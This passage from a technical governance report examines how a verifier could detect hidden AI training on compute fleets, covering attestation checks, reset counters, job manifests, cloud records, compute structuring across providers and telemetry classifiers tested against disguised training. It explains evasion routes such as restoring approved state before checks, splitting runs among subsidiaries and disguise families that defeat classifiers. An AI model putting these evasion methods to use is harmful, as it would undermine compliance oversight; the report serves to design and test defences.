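| 18 days | 54.9% | 7.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The table applies to one chip, or to a fleet if all its chips leave the accepted state together and the verifier checks them all at once. Checking individual chips at random requires less checking. The hidden run takes about 20% of the fleet's chip-hours, however the operator spreads it across the chips, so a check on a random chip at a random moment has about a 20% chance of catching it. With an average of 24 such checks across the fleet, roughly one every four days, the operator would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. If chips were outside the accepted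 state for only a thousandth of the chip-hours, the verifier would need an average of about 4,600 checks for the same result.

These calculations assume that the operator can't foresee a check and can't restore the accepted state before it has to answer. If it can restore the state in time, the checks will miss every departure, however frequent they are, so the response deadline is as important as the rate of checks. On an H100, according to Gu and colleagues, a change of security mode takes effect only after a reset, so an operator that had left confidential mode would have to reset the GPU and restart the approved virtual machine. The verifier could time this on identical hardware and set a shorter deadline. It would have to check the virtual machine as well as the GPU.

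The verifier also needs a rule for missing answers. An operator could let the deadline pass during a hidden run and blame a network fault. With 24 random checks and a fifth of the chip-hours in hidden use, the operator would have to do this about five times, so a verifier who excuses a 20% failure rate could not reliably detect hidden use on this scale. An unanswered check should count as a departure until the operator explains it with evidence.

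Sampling can make a long hidden run very risky, but it can't guarantee that a verifier catches every brief departure. To guarantee that, the gap between checks would have to be shorter than the quickest possible departure. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate how much processor time this would take on a small device. One check of 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, about half a second at 8 MHz. If malware can do its work in one million cycles, the device can spend at most 1/(1 + 3.6), or 21.7%, of its time on useful work. A verifier looking for a large training run can tolerate longer gaps, because the operator's departures have to add up to weeks.

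### Logs of software loaded after start-up

A verifier who checks only once a month can still detect a five-minute departure from the accepted state if the programs run are recorded in an append-only log tied to a virtual machine's measurement registers. At the next check, the verifier recalculates the hash chain from the log and compares the result with the signed register value. If the operator ran a training program on day 12 and then deleted its entry, the two values wouldn't match.

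Processors for confidential virtual machines already have registers that can be updated at runtime. Firmware source code from Intel (2025) contains a function that hashes a piece of data, updates one of these registers, and adds an entry to the event log. The verifier has to trust the software that makes the entries, because the register doesn't change if a program starts and the software doesn't record it.

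Even a complete log records what the machine loaded but not what happened to the program afterwards. The altered login program described by Bratus and colleagues would have appeared in such a log as the approved version. The log also ends when the virtual machine stops, and a new virtual machine begins with fresh registers. An operator could shut down the approved machine, train on the same GPUs in an unapproved one, and then start the approved machine again with a clean log. The verifier needs separate evidence of the restart to detect this.

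Current GPU reports show the chip's state only at the time of the request. According to Google Cloud, an NVIDIA GPU report contains a request and response in version 1.1.0 of the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for checking a device's identity and firmware. For its network devices, NVIDIA (2025) lists eight supported SPDM 1.1 commands, for tasks such as fetching certificates, answering a challenge and returning measurements. None of them fetches a log or reports that something has changed since the last request. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is a newer version, 1.4.0, but a newer protocol would help a verifier only if the chip also kept a history to send.

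An auditor who arrives at the end of the period will also find it hard to confirm that earlier checks took place. The Linux developer Lukas Wunner pointed out in February 2024 that the standard log entry for an SPDM challenge to a device contains only the nonce. The device's signature covers a hash of all the messages in the exchange, so nobody can verify the signature later from the nonce alone. Whoever makes the checks would have to store the complete exchanges, preferably somewhere the operator can't edit them.

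### Counters of resets and updates

A reset counter would provide the evidence of restarts that a log lacks. The hardware adds one to the counter at every reset, and no software can lower it. If two valid reports a month apart both give a count of 12, the chip didn't reset in between. Since an H100 changes its security mode only after a reset, this would also show that it stayed in confidential mode for the whole month. If the count has risen to 14, the operator has to explain two resets. Leaving confidential mode and returning once would cause two resets, but so would two routine repairs, so the verifier would have to compare the count with maintenance records.

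An update counter would do the same for firmware. The H100's attestation key already depends on its firmware, so a changed key shows that the firmware version changed. However, if the chip derives this key only from its fused secret and the firmware measurements, restoring the old firmware also restores the old key. The verifier would then see the same key at both checks and could not tell from it whether the chip had run other firmware in between.

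NVIDIA's reference values cover many versions at once, so they don't close this gap. An IETF wiki page reproduces part of the list from April 2025, including GPU driver 535.104.05, which is older than both drivers Gu and colleagues tested. An operator could go back to an older driver with a known weakness, use it, and return to the current one. Even a check made while the older driver was running would find matching measurements, unless the verifier kept its own shorter list of approved versions.

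For either counter to be useful, the chip must preserve it through a loss of power, protect it from all software outside the trusted firmware, and include it in the signed report. The counter must also be large enough never to return to an earlier value. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon explain that a single bit marking "changed" or "unchanged" would be unsafe because an attacker could return it to its earlier value within two requests. Their own clock has 64 bits and would take more than 70,000 years to wrap around at 8 MHz. The underlying device in their design also keeps a request counter that only the attestation software can update, and it rejects any request whose number isn't higher than the last.

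NVIDIA's published GPU claims don't include how long the chip has been running, so the verifier can't infer a restart from them. A restart count kept inside the GPU would become evidence only if NVIDIA documented it and the chip signed it. Ideally the chip would also count each new encrypted session with a virtual machine, because the host can move a GPU from one virtual machine to another.

### Keys that work only in the accepted state

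A verifier can also tie a secret key to the accepted state, so that the operator loses the key when the machine leaves that state. The TPM offers a form of this by releasing a key only while its measurement registers hold specified values. Bratus and colleagues showed that the key remains available after an attacker alters the running program, because the registers describe the software as the computer loaded it.

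Keys that exist only in working memory can give better evidence of continuity. A confidential virtual machine can create a fresh key when it starts and put a hash of the matching certificate into its attestation report, as CENSUS did to link the CPU and GPU reports. Suppose the approved software never copies the private key elsewhere. If the virtual machine signs the verifier's nonce with that key on day 1 and again on day 60, it can't have restarted in between, because a restart would have destroyed the key.

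The GPU has a similar secret. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver in the virtual machine and the H100 agree on a master secret at the start of a session and derive all their encryption keys from it. Resetting the GPU deletes these keys and wipes its memory. If the approved software in the virtual machine could confirm that its original session with the GPU was still open, the verifier would know that nobody had reset the GPU since the session began.

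The operator could still pause the virtual machine, use the GPU for something else, and then resume the virtual machine. The approved software would therefore have to answer nonces frequently and confirm each time that the GPU session was intact. H100 servers have the necessary keys, but somebody would have to write and inspect the program that uses them. The verifier would also have to accept some breaks, because few servers run for 90 days without an update or a crash. Each restart would create a new key and leave a gap for the operator to explain.

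Short-lived certificates are a simpler arrangement. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, describes how a machine can include fresh attestation evidence when it requests a certificate for a key. A verifier could issue certificates that expire after a day and renew them only for machines in the accepted state. But the operator would know when each renewal was due, so it could take a machine out of the accepted state right after one renewal and restore it for the next, and the certificate would stay valid in the meantime. Unless leaving the accepted state destroys the key, daily renewal would show only that the machine was in that state at each renewal.

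A state-bound key also doesn't stop a chip from training without it. The key provides evidence only if the operator has to keep showing that they still have it.

### Training that never leaves the accepted state

These remedies all look for departures from the accepted state, so their value depends on what the verifier has accepted. If the fleet must run an image that can only perform inference, an operator who wants to train has to replace the image or break into it. Random checks, a restart counter, or the loss of a key can reveal the replacement.

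If the verifier has accepted a general-purpose image, the operator can run a training script in it without changing anything the verifier measures. The GPU doesn't reset, the session stays open, and no unapproved program appears in the log. The chips spend no time outside the accepted state, so the chance of escaping detection is e^(−r × 0), or 100%, at any checking rate r, even if the operator trains on all 16,384 chips for the full 90 days.

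## Which job a chip was working for

State checks can't expose an operator that trains inside an approved general-purpose image, so the verifier has to find out what the chips were computing and which chips were working together. A full record of job membership would list the job each chip worked on in every hour of the reporting period and the customer who ordered that job. The verifier could then apply the Commission's hardware formula to each job separately.

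The EU threshold is cumulative for each model, so the verifier would also need to know which jobs contributed to the same model. A valid attestation report supplies only the chip's identity for this record.

Without the record, a verifier can also misjudge what an individual chip was doing, because some chips take part in training without running a backward pass.

### Chips that only generate text

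In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Producing the attempts takes only forward passes, and developers often give that work to separate chips. One example is INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect released in 2025. Contributors in different places ran the generating machines and connected them to the project over the ordinary internet. The work went in a loop:

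1. A central group of training machines sends out the model's current parameters.
2. The generating machines download the parameters, attempt mathematics and programming problems, and send back the text.
3. Software scores the answers.
4. The training machines run backward passes on the scored text, update the parameters, and send out the new version.

Generation continues during step 4 with slightly older parameters, so neither group has to wait for the other.

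A verifier who examined one of the generating machines would have found a chip running forward passes, much like a chip used to answer customers' questions. Each new version of the model takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so repeated downloads of that size might have looked unusual. But an inference service also downloads new models, though less often. The machine was part of a training run only because other machines elsewhere trained on its text. Even Prime Intellect had to check the returned text for signs that a contributor's machine had used the wrong model.

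*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes runs that a developer spreads across several clusters from runs that rely on contributions from a community, and warns that both could make training harder to detect. An operator can divide work in the same way within a single data centre. Suppose the operator of the example fleet uses its 3,200 hidden chips for reinforcement learning on a model with N parameters, and generates ten tokens for every one it trains on. For each token it trains on, generation takes 10 × 2N = 20N operations and the update takes 6N, so generation accounts for 20/26, or 77%, of the total. If all the chips achieve the same utilisation, about 2,460 of them only generate text and about 740 update the parameters.

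A perfect detector of backward passes would find only the 740 chips that run them. If the whole job used 10^25 operations, the verifier would attribute 2.3 × 10^24 of them to training, which is less than a quarter of the EU threshold. It would accept that the other 2,460 chips were used for inference. To get the right total for the job, the verifier needs evidence that both groups of chips worked on it.

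The operator may not decide which job a chip is working for until after the work is done. For example, it can serve customers in March, keep the answers, and train on them in May. The chips do the same work in March whether or not the operator later trains on the answers, so a record made at the time can't show which job they were working for unless the verifier can also trace where the answers went.

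### Tying a device to a job

The most familiar evidence comes from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. Its records typically include a job number, the account that submitted the job, the servers it ran on, and the start and end times. With a list of the device identifiers in each server, a verifier can work out which chips ran each job. A cloud tenant normally can't edit these records, though it can give its job a misleading name. The operator can edit them, and can also start a job without using the scheduler.

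The cloud company's records also become less precise once a tenant rents whole machines. A tenant with 400 servers can run its own scheduler on them, divide them among dozens of jobs, and change the division every hour. The cloud company then knows who rented the servers and for how long, but only the tenant has the job records.

A signed job manifest would list a job's device identifiers, customer, start and end times and a hash of its program, with a signature over the whole list. An operator could still sign a false manifest, but couldn't change it unnoticed once the verifier had a copy. The verifier could also look for inconsistencies, such as two manifests that claim the same chip for the same hour, or chips that appear in no manifest.

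Who could falsify a manifest depends on who holds the signing key. If the operator holds it, the operator can sign a false manifest. If the key is held by approved software inside a confidential virtual machine, and the attestation report ties the key to that software, the operator would have to break into the virtual machine or find a flaw in the software to do the same. A tenant that supplies the program could still lie about its purpose, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it is for.

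Shared session keys would be evidence that servers were working together. The approved software on each server could prove its state to the other servers, receive a secret key for the job, and encrypt its traffic with that key. If 400 servers can all answer a challenge with the same key, the software admitted all 400 to one group. This doesn't show that every server contributed to the computation, since some may have sat idle with the key in memory.

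The key is even weaker evidence that two servers were not working together. The operator could give each half of a training run a different key, then pass data between the halves through a machine that holds both keys. If the software lets anyone export the key, the operator could also copy it to servers outside the group. The session keys that Gu and colleagues recovered on the H100 protect traffic between one virtual machine and its GPU, so they don't identify a larger job or its members.

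Finally, the chips could attest to their connections. NVIDIA's optional claim about interfaces to NVSwitches already describes part of the wiring inside a server. A fuller version would have each chip and network card sign the identities of the devices at the other end of its links, perhaps with a count of the data exchanged. To falsify signed counts, an operator would have to tamper with the hardware or its firmware, which is much harder than editing a log. But the operator could avoid the measured links by sending data through the host computer and an ordinary network card. INTELLECT-2's generating machines needed no special links to the training machines, so a verifier who looked only at fast connections between chips would have missed the generating machines.

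Signed counts would still help with conventional training, where chips exchange large amounts of data at nearly every step. Chips that exchanged heavy traffic probably worked on the same job, which could be training or serving a model too large for one server. To tell which, the verifier would have to combine the counts with evidence about the kind of work.

### What cloud companies already record

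Cloud companies already hold some of this evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use these companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A cloud company would secure its customers' models, keep records, verify what customers do, report to the authorities what the law requires and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

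Heim and colleagues argue that a company can do much of this with data it mostly already collects for billing, maintenance and legal compliance. They say the company can probably use this data to work out a workload's type, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computation it used. The company can't learn what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

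*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) builds on the proposal and describes what companies collect at each level of detail. The right-hand column below shows how this applies to identifying which job a chip was working for.

| Data | Who collects it now | What it says about the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and type of accelerators, length of use | All providers, because customers request hardware in advance | An upper limit on the customer's computation |
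| Network traffic between servers, data entering and leaving, energy use | Providers, to monitor their equipment | Which servers may have worked together |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some providers | A better estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, training data and training settings | Nobody, for reasons of privacy | The actual computation |

These records are quite reliable for linking a chip to a paying customer, but less reliable for dividing a customer's rented chips into jobs. Traffic between servers can help with the second task. If 200 servers exchange data constantly with one another and never with the customer's other 200, they are probably running a separate job. The customer can hide this pattern by adding meaningless traffic.

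The evidence is much weaker where the AI developer owns the data centre, because the firm writes the records about itself. Heim and colleagues extend the legal duty to such firms so that a developer can't escape the rules by calling its computation internal use. They also say that making workload classification methods resistant to evasion is an unsolved problem.

### Runs split across providers

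Seferis and Fist call a developer's attempt to split or disguise a run compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a bank transfer into amounts too small to report. They distinguish three ways to do it:

- *Sequential workloads.* The developer trains for a while at one provider, takes the half-trained model to another, and continues there.
- *Parallel workloads.* Several providers or accounts each run a copy of the model on different data, and the copies periodically exchange updates.
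- *Masking.* The developer makes training look like something else, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that it resembles inference.

Seferis and Fist's detection method assumes that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that these companies keep the records described above and check their customers' identities, and that they share information about large workloads with one another or with a regulator. It also assumes that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist consider the method a success if evading it stretches a hidden run to three years or more, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

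Each provider first classifies its own workloads. It asks the customer what each workload is and accepts the answer if it is training. Otherwise it compares three quantities with fixed limits: total operations, operations per second, and the rate of data transfer between servers. A workload above all three limits counts as training, one above only one or two counts as "potentially training", and one below all three counts as something else. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested limit at this stage is 10^24, so that providers also catch the pieces of a larger run.

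The next step is to gather each customer's workloads that might be training, then add up those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data. If a combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed could train a frontier model within three to four years, somebody inspects the customer. For example, a developer might divide a run of 10^26 operations into 20 successive rentals of 5 × 10^24 each. Every rental is far below the legal threshold but above the limit of 10^24, so all 20 count toward the total, which is 10^26.

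Seferis and Fist argue that masking fails because it can only add activity. A developer can generate fake traffic or perform useless calculations, but can't reduce the operations or communication that training needs. Real training therefore stays above the limits. They argue for the method but did not test it on real workloads. They note that the workload data cloud companies have published isn't representative of frontier training.

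Rahman and Tajdari point out the dependence on each provider's classification, but this matters less for a workload above the limits, because the method flags it whether or not it looks like training. The method therefore also flags large inference services. At the example fleet's 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so any customer that runs more than about 320 of them at that rate for the period exceeds 10^24 operations. In the example, the method would label as "potentially training" both the 13,000 chips that honestly serve customers and the 3,200 that are secretly training.

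Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training, which keeps the number of inspections manageable. A regulator willing to inspect every large inference customer would need only a crude classifier, but inspecting only the suspicious ones would require each provider to use telemetry to tell training from inference accurately.

The limits can also miss the machines that generate text for reinforcement learning. One server of eight H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. Its speed would also be far below the limit, and it would exchange little data with other servers compared with machines in a training cluster. The provider would classify its work as something other than training and leave it out of the next step. If thousands of such servers supplied text to one run, the provider would count the machines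 that update the model but miss most of the others.

### Matching customers across records

The sum for each customer is accurate only if the customer is correctly identified. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers share customer identifiers instead of legal names, to protect privacy. This works only if all providers use the same identifier for the same customer. If each assigns its own number, the regulator can't tell that customer 417 at one provider is customer 88 at another.

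A developer can also rent through several companies that it controls. Suppose it divides a 100-day run of 10^26 operations equally among 20 apparently unrelated customers. Each would perform 5 × 10^24 operations, at about 5.8 × 10^17 per second. A single customer would need nearly twice that rate, about 1.06 × 10^18 per second, to reach 10^26 operations in three years, so none of the 20 would exceed the final limits on its own. To detect the run, the regulator would have to know that the customers have the same owner or notice that they exchange data.

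Seferis and Fist expect the data exchange to be noticeable because a conventional training run has little reason to communicate with the outside world. A workload that looks like training but regularly sends out large files is therefore suspicious. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly argues that combining cloud companies' utilisation and traffic records in a government information-sharing programme could reveal a run split among those companies.

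Newer training methods need much less communication. In one called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, DiLoCo's developers could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 500. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run across ten sites needs about 1.6 times the computation. For 10,000 sites, Epoch AI estimates roughly six times the computation.

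Those costs might discourage a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, but a state could well accept them. Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be large for a frontier model and would come at regular intervals. One full copy of a model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. They also note that the early experiments they cite used only four sites of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters.

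Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently. Some models consist of "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the input. If a developer could train each expert at a different provider and combine them at the end, there would be hardly any traffic between providers to detect before then. They say that hardware attestation might then become necessary. It would have to include evidence of which job each chip was working for.

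### Knowing the customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires companies to learn much more about who uses their chips. The Bureau, which administers export controls for the US Department of Commerce, wants to stop companies from restricted countries from renting computing power abroad on chips they couldn't import. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

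The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide a restricted company with more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that already served such companies above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and stresses that applying by then is not enough.

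The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The news site TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work among themselves.

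To comply, companies have to find out a good deal about customers:

- *Ownership.* Suppliers need information on how a data centre checks whether restricted parties own or control its customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that they must keep records of those checks.
- *The customer's own customers.* The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides it with models.
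- *Changes after delivery.* If a data centre later starts serving a restricted company above the limit, it needs authorisation, even if the chips never move.

If a data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

The rule mostly does not take the workload into account. The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can access, regardless of how long the customer uses it or for what. A restricted company with access to 750 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 operations in just over a year, enough for a training run at the EU threshold, without exceeding the limit. If the company had access to 1,000 H100s, the data centre's supplier would need a licence, even if the company used the chips only to answer customers' questions.

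One exemption depends on the purpose of the computation. Companies may provide computing power without a licence if the customer uses it exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A system that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The supplier has to tell the Bureau who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. These facts don't show that the chips ran a recommender system. Katten advises data centres to get statements from customers about their intended use, including any training, and a contractual right to audit them. It also warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days.

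Whether chips worked on the same job could also affect how the limit applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule is unclear on whether a data centre must add together the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. Two such customers with 700 H100s each might be unrelated, or they might be training one model together. Customer checks can reveal a common owner, but two independent companies can also share a job.

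These checks become harder when the customer sells access to a model. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a training customer is usually a large, identifiable company that commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs. A cloud company may know exactly who rents its chips but very little about who sends the requests.

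Similar limits would apply to the assurance framework announced by G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. An operator like G42 can verify its customers' identities and owners, which helps show that no restricted company rents its chips. To show what an approved customer did with the chips, it would also need job records that a verifier could check independently, because G42 runs the data centres and would otherwise be vouching for its own compliance.

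The ownership records that the American rule requires could still help with the customer-matching problem that Seferis and Fist describe. If every provider identified each customer by its ultimate parent, a regulator could count the rentals of 20 subsidiaries as one customer's. To keep its rentals separate, the developer would then have to find 20 partners it doesn't own.

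## Telling training from inference by telemetry

Better ownership records would help a regulator add up a developer's rentals, but they wouldn't show how the rented chips were used. To tell the 13,000 chips in the example fleet that serve customers from the 3,200 secretly used for training, a verifier needs readings that differ between inference and training.

### How the two kinds of work differ physically

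After the forward and backward passes of a training step, a part of the program called the optimiser updates the model's parameters. Inference involves neither the backward pass nor this update.

In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) measured how these phases affect power draw. They trained language models on a server with eight NVIDIA A100s and took readings ten times a second. With RoBERTa, a small model, each step took about a second. Power dipped slightly between the two passes and dropped further at the end of the step, when all eight chips had to synchronise before starting the next one. At that point, the chips drew 75% of their rated power with RoBERTa, 50% with GPT-NeoX, a larger model, and 20% with Flan-T5, which is what they draw when idle.

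The optimiser update also leaves a trace. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into an H200 and found that the chip is quieter during the update than during the forward or backward pass, probably because memory speed limits the update.

Inference has a different power pattern. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token at a time. Patel and colleagues found that power spiked at the start of each request, often above the chip's rating, then settled at a lower, steady level for the longer generation phase. Power is steady in this phase because the chip spends most of its time reading from memory. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) gives the same explanation and argues that it is not specific to NVIDIA's recent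 Blackwell chips.

Training also takes more memory than inference for the same model. The chip has to store the parameters, the calculated changes to them and the optimiser's running averages. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, this typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, against 2 bytes for inference. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 112 GB to train and 14 GB to serve, before counting temporary data. However, inference servers often fill spare memory with stored data from ongoing conversations, so full memory doesn't prove that a chip is training a model.

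Finally, chips that train one model together exchange data at the same moments, whereas chips that serve a large model together exchange data at times that depend on when requests arrive.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA's management library, NVML, provides on every recent NVIDIA GPU. The table shows how each relates to these differences.

| Counter | What training does to it | Why inference can look similar |
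| --- | --- | --- |
| Power draw, GPU utilisation | Rise during the passes and fall when chips wait for each other | Processing prompts also runs the chip at full power |
| Memory used | Rises with the optimiser's data | Stored conversations fill the memory |
| Memory utilisation (how busy the memory is) | Changes between the passes and the update | Generating tokens keeps the memory busy |
| Temperature | Follows power with a delay | The same |
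| Processor clock, memory clock | Can fall when the chip reaches its power limit | The same |
| Data sent to and received from the host (two counters) | Rises when the chip loads training data or saves the model | The host also sends requests and new models |

None of the nine signals measures traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic that training produces, but it could have detected only indirect effects of that traffic, such as pauses in power and utilisation. Elsewhere, they list NVLink throughput as a signal that a fuller monitor could add.

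Readings taken once a second are also too infrequent to show the phases of a one-second training step, because they can only reveal cycles of at least two seconds. The classifier therefore relies on longer cycles and on coarser patterns, such as how much power varies over half a minute.

A simpler test would use the average ratio of calculation to memory access, since generating tokens involves little calculation per byte read. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on an H100 with 286 configurations that did no training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Processing prompts at full numerical precision matched training almost exactly. They concluded that a classifier has to use changes in activity over time.

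### Power use in Azure's clusters

Patel and colleagues also examined training and inference clusters in production at a large cloud provider. They measured power for whole rows of server racks:

| | Training | Interactive inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak power, as a share of the power provided | 97% | 79% |
| Largest rise within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term variations |

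Individual servers reached similar peak power in training and inference clusters. Rows of servers differed because training chips peak together, while inference servers peak when their own requests arrive, so their peaks partly offset each other. This supports using synchronised power swings as a sign of training. It also shows that, at production scale, the swings can be slow enough to detect with one reading per second.

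However, Patel and colleagues already knew which cluster did what and did not try to identify unknown work. Their inference cluster served people waiting for answers, whereas a fleet that generates synthetic data around the clock would have no daily cycle. The absence of power swings doesn't prove inference either, because sudden changes strain the power supply and operators have good reason to smooth them out. Patel and colleagues recommend that training clusters do so.

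### Earlier classifiers

Researchers had been classifying GPU workloads for some years, mostly to help data centres run efficiently. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues wanted to know how fully a university was using its accelerators and to plan future systems.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published data from 3,430 labelled jobs on a research cluster and challenged others to identify the type of neural network in each. Their own random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used seven GPU metrics recorded over one minute to distinguish 26 network types with up to 93% accuracy. Accuracy was about 82% when the minute came from the start of a job, possibly because programs load data in similar ways whatever network they train.

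Every labelled job in this work was a training job, so the experiment did not test whether a classifier can distinguish AI from other computing, or training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless cite it as evidence that a classifier can make the first distinction.

In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic tests of workload classifiers against deliberate evasion and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power readings. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari tested evasion and reported a false-positive rate for a classifier that uses power along with the other counters.

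### A classifier tested on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on GPUs ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. The runs add up to about 117 GPU-hours and 445,310 sets of readings:

- 867 training runs, of which 421 were disguised. The others included ordinary supervised training, training spread over several GPUs, and fine-tuning, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.
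- 352 inference runs, including 264 with language models. The largest model had 671 billion parameters.
- 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, as well as idle GPUs.

The paper reports these run counts consistently, but its counts of distinct workloads vary. One passage gives 93 training, 40 inference and 19 other workloads, 152 in total. A table lists 16 others, which makes 149, and another passage gives the total as 162. The difference doesn't change the measured accuracy, but it leaves some doubt about how varied the non-AI work was.

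The method works as follows:

1. The program divides each run into windows of 30 seconds. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings.
2. It calculates 166 features for each window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average or spread of one counter. Others describe repetition over time or the relation between two counters.
3. A random forest of 400 decision trees estimates the probability that the window shows training.
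4. To test the forest, the researchers divide the runs into five groups. The forest learns from four groups and classifies the fifth, and they repeat this until each group has served as the test.

All windows from one run stay in the same group. Otherwise the forest could learn from one half-minute of a run and be tested on the next, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Separate runs of the same workload can still be split between the learning data and the test data.

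The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate). Rahman and Tajdari present these as results for ordinary, undisguised work, but the test covered 1,396 runs and only 983 runs were undisguised, so the 98.2% must include disguised training.

They also ran two harder tests, using only undisguised work. The classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on workloads absent from its training data. When they tested it on each of nine GPU models after training it on the other eight, it made no errors on any model except the B200, where its accuracy was 99.8% according to a table and 99.4% according to the text. Training on a single GPU model worked less well, especially when the researchers trained on consumer GPUs and tested on data-centre GPUs.

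The perfect scores on undisguised work are hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-positive rate, because nobody disguised inference as training. Teaching a classifier to catch disguised training may also make it more likely to mistake ordinary inference for training, which would explain some of the false positives.

### Results for disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, measured how many the current classifier caught, and added the new examples to the data it learned from. At first the classifier had learned only from ordinary work, and it missed some disguises entirely. Once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

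A real evader might use a disguise that the verifier has never seen. The study simulated this by leaving one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data.

| Broad class of disguise | Families | Detection when the family was new to the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing how busy the chip is | 6 | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 1 | 98% |
| Imitating other work | 2 | 99–100% |
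| Making training resemble inference | 3 | 87–100% |
| Combined methods | 2 | 98–100% |
| Disguises across several GPUs | 4 | 99.6–100% |
| Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 43–87% |

The average is 95.2% over the first 18 families and 92.2% over all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give the average as 98.2%, which is the accuracy from the main test.

An average over families is the right measure only if the evader picks one at random. A determined operator would try several and use the one that works best, so the lowest detection rates are more informative. One family escaped detection about 41% of the time even when the evader had no knowledge of the classifier.

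Rahman and Tajdari compare an evader who knows the classifier to a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals it. But they released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, so an evader could practise on it without stealing anything. A regulator would need to train its own version on secret data, and an evader might still learn something from the public one. The researchers don't yet know whether several more rounds would make the classifier generally resistant to such attacks.

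The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging, because large models need many chips. But all four families ran on servers with at most eight GPUs. The paper also doesn't give separate false-positive rates for the tests on unseen disguises, so a verifier can't tell how many honest customers the classifier would flag at those detection rates.

### More detailed counters

GPUs can record far more than these nine readings. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters that describe each small program, or kernel, that a GPU runs. It collects these counters with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool programmers use to find out why their code is slow.

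Wave is instead designed to determine how large a model the operator is serving. A customer who pays for a large model might want to know that the operator hasn't substituted a smaller one. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, tests claims set 25% above and 25% below a model's true size. It can check either a minimum or a maximum size.

| | Nine NVML counters | Wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
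| Readings | General activity of the chip, once a second | Detailed counters for each kernel |
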